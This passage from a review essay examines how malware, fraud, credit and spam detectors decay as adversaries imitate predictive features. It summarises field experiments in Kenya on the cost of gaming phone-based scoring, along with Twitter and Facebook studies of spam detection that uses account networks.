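The researchers then simulated attacks by changing a few entries in an app's list of features. They did not build any modified apps, so some altered lists may describe apps that could not exist or would no longer be harmful. Accuracy on the altered lists also fell as the gap grew, with a correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 between the length of the gap and the loss of accuracy, depending on the features and the device. In several cases accuracy fell faster on the altered lists than on unaltered apps, particularly with static features. An ageing model may therefore become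 easier to fool before its accuracy on unaltered apps drops much.

A second method of simulating attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers traced this to their own rules for keeping the lists valid, which had removed most of the changes before the classifiers processed them. If they had not found this cause, the low success rate could have looked like evidence of robustness.

They compared models trained on a single year of data with models trained on all the data up to a given year to find out what retraining restores.

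| Features and device | Unaltered apps, one year of training | Unaltered apps, all earlier years | Simulated attack, one year of training | Simulated attack, all earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 80.7% | 82.7% | 49.8% | 56.3% |
| Static, real phone | 86.1% | 87.4% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Dynamic, emulator | 74.3% | 60.5% | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| Dynamic, real phone | 78.2% | 69.3% | 77.3% | 66.6% |

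With static features, retraining helped a little on unaltered apps and somewhat more under attack, though accuracy under attack remained far lower. With dynamic features, the models trained on more years did worse in both conditions, possibly because they had learned system behaviour from old data that newer apps no longer show. The paper's summary says retraining reduces the loss of robustness without eliminating it, which is too favourable for the dynamic-feature results.

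The study is of limited use for understanding fraud. The simulated attacks used the same method every year, so the results show only how old models respond to a fixed kind of manipulation. They don't show whether malware authors were adapting to the detectors.

### What retraining hides

Retraining often works well by the usual measures. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of data and tested it on each later month of a 14-month collection. Without retraining, the detector's AUC never fell below 0.9986, so a team that watched only AUC would have seen no problem. But malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of each month's malware, and the detector caught only 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. The detector's threshold, set to flag 0.1% of harmless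 files, also flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of them in two of the months. With monthly retraining, the share of malware caught in the last two months rose from 96.2% to 99.5%, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 0.19% in every month except January.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that companies usually retrain a fraud classifier every day. Retraining helps an operator who needs to stop malware or fraud now, but it removes the evidence needed to tell whether a feature follows the target property. A record of such a system combines the scores of hundreds of different models, so steady performance may mean that one sound feature kept working or that many short-lived ones replaced each other.

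Suppose thieves use unfamiliar devices in spring, switch to the victims' own devices by summer and then make purchases at unusual hours until autumn. A model retrained every week could adapt to each change and keep an AUC near 0.9 all year, while copies frozen in spring and summer would each fail within months. An evaluator would need the frozen copies to see that none of the features had stayed predictive, but could not tell from them whether thieves had dropped a feature because the model detected it or for some other reason.

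Ozechi's work gives a rough idea of how much a model can change when it is retrained. For individual payments, Ozechi identified the five input fields that mattered most to the original Isolation Forest, replaced them with typical values and measured how far the score moved. In models retrained on all the data so far, replacing these fields moved the score 72% to 77% as far as replacing the retrained models' own top five fields. Even after the first retraining, the old and new models relied on overlapping but different evidence, so an audit of the original would have described its successor only in part.

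If a company blocks every payment with a certain pattern, it rarely learns which ones were fraudulent, so its later training data contain almost no confirmed frauds with that pattern. A retrained model may then give the pattern less weight, even though blocking those payments was stopping fraud, and thieves could start using it again. The company would probably record this as a new wave of fraud and retrain again.

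A retrained model may therefore have learned only another proxy. Its score on last month's payments is not enough to predict how long that proxy will keep working, because that depends partly on how hard it is for fraudsters to imitate.

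## Field studies of what imitation costs

Researchers can measure how hard a feature is to imitate by paying people to change it and recording how much they change it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this with smartphone users in Kenya, where many lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Applicants have a reason to game such systems, and the paper cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

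### Paying people to change how they use their phones

The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of their phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid participants according to the app's prediction of a personal trait, such as income or performance on a reasoning test. They already knew the true values from a survey and test at enrolment.

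In control weeks, participants earned the same amount however they used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a random payment for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as having a certain trait, such as a high income. Some saw only this goal, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different amounts of phone use.

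Random assignment separates imitation from ordinary drift. A holiday, a network fault or a change in call prices affects all participants, whatever the app is paying them for, if anything. If the people paid for texts send more of them than everyone else, the payment is the likely cause. The researchers also know that the target property has stayed the same, because sending more texts for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. The Chinese payment platform's records had neither safeguard, so they could not show whether fraudsters or holiday shoppers had caused the January dip.

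### What each behaviour cost

Björkegren and colleagues used a version of the best-response model described earlier, with a cost that grows faster the further people move from their normal behaviour. Changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs ½·c·d², where c differs between behaviours. If a rule pays β for each action, a person gains most by choosing

d = β / c

The researchers estimated c from how strongly people responded to the random payments, so c includes effort and inconvenience as well as the phone bill. The last column of the table follows from their estimates.

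| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents per action²) | Implied cost of ten extra a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| A call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 97 cents |
| Receiving texts from an additional person | 6.04 | $3.02 |

At one cent per action, these costs imply about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. Calls depend more on other people's time than texts do, and incoming calls depend on someone else choosing to call.

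The individual estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, each cent offered per text raised the number sent by an estimated 24.5 a week, but the standard error was 16.1, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The evidence that people responded to payments in general is much stronger (p < 0.001 across all the behaviours together). Some payments also changed behaviours that they did not reward. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them. The final cost model left out such side effects because most were estimated too imprecisely to use.

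An online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) lists the costs of all the behaviours they tested. The highest, about 184 billion, is for time spent within half a kilometre of the research centre. This figure is better read as "no measurable response to these payments" than as a price, partly because the estimation method pushes uncertain costs upwards. The behaviours are also measured in different units, so the cost of one more call is not directly comparable with the cost of one more second of average call length.

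People also varied in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier, and the person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th. This variation is the main reason gaming harms predictions. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, the researchers could subtract 20 from every count, but when some people send 40 and others none, the count partly measures how good each person is at gaming the app.

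### Hidden and disclosed rules

Björkegren and colleagues compared two ways of building a rule. The ordinary one used LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and assumed that people would go on behaving as they had in control weeks. The manipulation-aware one chose its weights to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x + β/c))²

where y is the payment a person should receive given their true trait, x is their normal behaviour and α is a constant. The term β/c is the change in behaviour that the rule itself is expected to cause. A larger weight on a cheap behaviour makes that behaviour less informative, so the method tends to reduce the weight or choose something else.

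The ordinary rule for income added 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The manipulation-aware rule still added 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It replaced received texts with evening texts, which were slightly harder to change. According to the cost model, the ordinary rule would lead a typical person to send 11 fewer texts a week, and the manipulation-aware rule only three fewer.

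The researchers then used both kinds of rule to pay people. The table shows the typical error in a payment, averaged over several traits.

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to change | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

An evaluator with only the control data would have picked the ordinary rule. The manipulation-aware rule had 11% lower error than the ordinary rule once participants could see the formula (p = 0.021), but only 2% lower error when the formula was hidden, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.089).

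Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues found that error rose by only 9.3% when an organisation moved from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed manipulation-aware one. Disclosing the manipulation-aware rule raised its error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret, which is about half the increase for the ordinary rule.

Secrecy worked fairly well over a single week. Among participants who saw only the goal, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw the formula. People asked to look like high earners without further guidance tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although these changes were small relative to the noise. Hardt and colleagues' warning that secrecy is not a robust defence still applies to a patient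 attacker. Participants had only a week and modest rewards, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to learn from the lender's decisions.

The gains probably overstate what the method would achieve on an average trait, since the researchers favoured traits for which the two rules differed. For income alone, the difference with disclosure was 5% and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495). Phone use was also a weak measure of income from the start. Ten behaviours together explained 2.6% of its variation, which would lower the payment error by only about 1.3% compared with paying everyone the same amount. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to a rule, but it doesn't show that phone records are a good way to judge income.

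### Retraining and guesswork as substitutes

Most companies handle gaming by retraining. Björkegren and colleagues show the danger of this in a simulation where one behaviour predicts the outcome well but is easy to change. Ordinary regression gives that behaviour a weight of 3.01. People respond by manipulating it, and retraining drops the weight to −0.02. They then stop manipulating it, so the next rule raises the weight to 3.01 again. The two alternating rules fit their training data well, with errors of 0.25 and 1.90, but their errors in use are about 4,200 and 1,500. A rule that accounts for manipulation has a higher training error, 7.27, but an error of only 6.86 in use. The researchers chose settings that make the problem large, so the cycle matters more than the size of the numbers.

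They also simulated retraining with the costs estimated in Kenya. The retrained rules came close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For the reasoning test, they eventually did worse than the rule that was never retrained. No participants experienced this sequence, so the result depends on the cost model, which predicted some outcomes poorly. For example, it forecast an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules, but the actual error was $4.64. Its forecast for the manipulation-aware rules was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual error of $4.13. The model seems better at identifying which rules are fragile than at predicting how badly they will fail.

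Asking people to guess the costs would be cheaper than running an experiment. The researchers asked 158 online workers and 13 experts how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour for a given payment. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Respondents thought making a call was 1.4 times as costly to change as sending a text, but the measured ratio was about 14. Even so, in simulations a rule based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the expected improvement for income, though it brought no improvement for the reasoning test. A rough idea of which behaviours cost little to change may therefore help, but an operator would not know in advance whether it would.

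### Credit signals that look cheap to copy

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied signals that an online shop receives from every visitor. They used roughly 270,000 purchases from a German furniture retailer that let customers pay after delivery, so each purchase was a small loan. Ten simple variables, such as device type, email provider and time of day, predicted default with an AUC of 0.696. A credit bureau score reached 0.683, and the two together reached 0.736.

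Customers could change some of these signals with almost no effort. Those who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals, but switching to capitals would not make anyone more able to pay.

Berg and colleagues accept that customers might change their online behaviour if lenders widely used such data, but argue that some signals are expensive to fake, such as owning a costly phone, and that others would require people to change their habits. The argument about habits is more convincing for ordinary shoppers than for fraudsters, who only need to remember the capital letter while filling in the form. The study measured how well the signals predicted default without giving anyone a reason to imitate them, so it cannot show how long they would remain predictive if people had one. The Kenyan results suggest that they might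 remain predictive for a while if customers did not know which details mattered.

### Features that depend on other accounts

Social networks have tried to find features that an account holder cannot change alone. Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011), in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, collected 485,721 Twitter accounts and identified 2,060 that spread links to malicious or fraudulent websites. They then rated 24 features by how hard it would be for a spammer to evade them. They defined the robustness of a feature F as

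R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C is the cost of evading the feature and P is the profit from the spam. They rated 14 features low, six medium and four high.

| Feature | Rating | What evasion would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Number of followers | Low | Buying followers |
| Share of tweets that contain links | Low | Posting harmless tweets in between |
| Share of followed accounts that follow back | Medium | Getting many strangers to follow back |
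| Age of the account | High | Obtaining an old account |
| Number of accounts followed, divided by their median follower count | High | Following popular accounts about half the time |

The last feature uses a median because a spammer could raise an average by following a few celebrities. To raise the median, a spammer who follows 2,000 accounts would need about 1,000 of them to be popular, leaving less room for likely victims. The spammer would mainly lose business, as would one who removed the malicious link from a spam message.

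Only some of these costs came from observed prices. Followers sold for between half a cent and five cents each, and someone had bid $1,550 for an established account with about 1,390 followers. Yang and colleagues rated most other features by reasoning about what a spammer would have to do. They did not vary incentives and observe the response, so their ratings are closer to the expert guesses in the Kenyan study than to its measured costs.

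They also found that spammers missed by three earlier detectors had more followers and tweets than spammers in general, and took this as a sign of evasion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that treats few followers as suspicious will tend to miss spammers with many followers, whether or not they acquired them to avoid detection. The trade in followers shows that evasion was possible and cheap, but not how many of the missed spammers had bought followers.

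Their detector caught 85% of the spammers, compared with 51% to 73% for the earlier detectors, and raised fewer false alarms. Nine of its 18 features had a low rating, so these results do not show that the robust features caused the improvement.

### How long the Twitter features lasted

Yang, Harkreader and Gu compared their features with four earlier detectors in the journal version of their work, *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013). For *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues rebuilt the 2013 detector, trained it on its original data and tested it on two newer groups of automated accounts. One group had promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, and the other had advertised products on Amazon.

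The detector caught 17% of the first group and 41% of the second, while wrongly flagging 14% and 15% of genuine accounts. It could therefore barely tell the first group, the political accounts, from genuine ones. The political accounts had detailed profiles with stolen photographs, posted a few ordinary messages a day and had thousands of followers, most of them real people. The operators had built plausible social networks by persuading real users to follow the accounts, in some cases with pictures of attractive women and provocative posts.

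The fall from 85% cannot be attributed to decay alone, because Yang and colleagues had trained their detector on accounts that spread malicious links, while the newer accounts promoted a politician or sold goods. A detector could miss the newer accounts because they had learned to imitate genuine users or because they were a different kind of account from the start. Separating these explanations would require testing the detector on later accounts with the same purpose as the original spammers.

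People had similar difficulty. Online workers whom Cresci and colleagues paid to classify accounts recognised 91% of traditional spambots but only 24% of newer ones. Methods that compared accounts with each other did much better. One, developed earlier by members of the same team, encoded each account's actions as a string of letters and looked for long sequences that many accounts shared. It caught 97% of the political accounts and 86% of the Amazon ones.

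Shared behaviour is a promising feature because hundreds of accounts reposting one candidate's messages within minutes leave a pattern, even if each profile looks convincing. Removing the pattern would also remove much of the benefit to the candidate. But the comparison favoured this approach, because Cresci and colleagues had identified the automated accounts by looking for similar behaviour. Both the labelling and the detector could have missed accounts that coordinated less visibly.

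Facebook applied the idea of network features on a much larger scale. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that summarises the properties and behaviour of an account's direct and indirect neighbours, such as the average age of its friends' accounts. Someone running an abusive account can rewrite their own profile in minutes but has little control over what their friends' friends do. The system learns first from many approximate, automatically produced labels and then from a few careful human ones.

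Xu and colleagues estimate that the system reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what other defences had achieved. This is strong evidence that the system is useful, because it comes from a working service whose attackers were free to respond. It is less informative about the cost of imitation, because a single figure for the whole system does not show which features attackers tried to copy or what they spent. Attackers can also avoid building a network by taking over a genuine account, which comes with real friends.

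### Why a measured cost can mislead

The Kenyan costs come from people in Nairobi who earned rewards of at most about $10 a week in 2019 and early 2020. Björkegren and colleagues suggest using market prices to model how costs would change if, for example, calls became cheaper. Larger rewards are harder to allow for, because the cost formula assumes that each additional action is more troublesome than the last. That is reasonable for someone typing texts by hand, but for someone with a program that sends them, the thousandth text may be as easy as the first. Yang and colleagues had already found software that posted tweets automatically and reworded one message into hundreds of variants.

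The participants were also members of the public who responded to an open invitation. A bank cannot randomly assign incentives to card thieves, who may have better tools and share them. An experiment with honest users could therefore make a feature look hard to imitate when thieves can already imitate it easily.

Being hard to change does not make a feature informative either. When Björkegren and colleagues restricted an ordinary model to the behaviours that were hardest to change, it lost useful predictors. In extreme cases, this restriction can leave a model with none.

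Account age on Twitter has a different weakness, which is that spam accounts also grow old if nobody removes them. Yang and colleagues rated account age as highly robust because nobody can change an account's creation date. Cresci and colleagues later checked 1,000 spam accounts from the original training data, created in 2009 on average, and found that 88.9% were still active.
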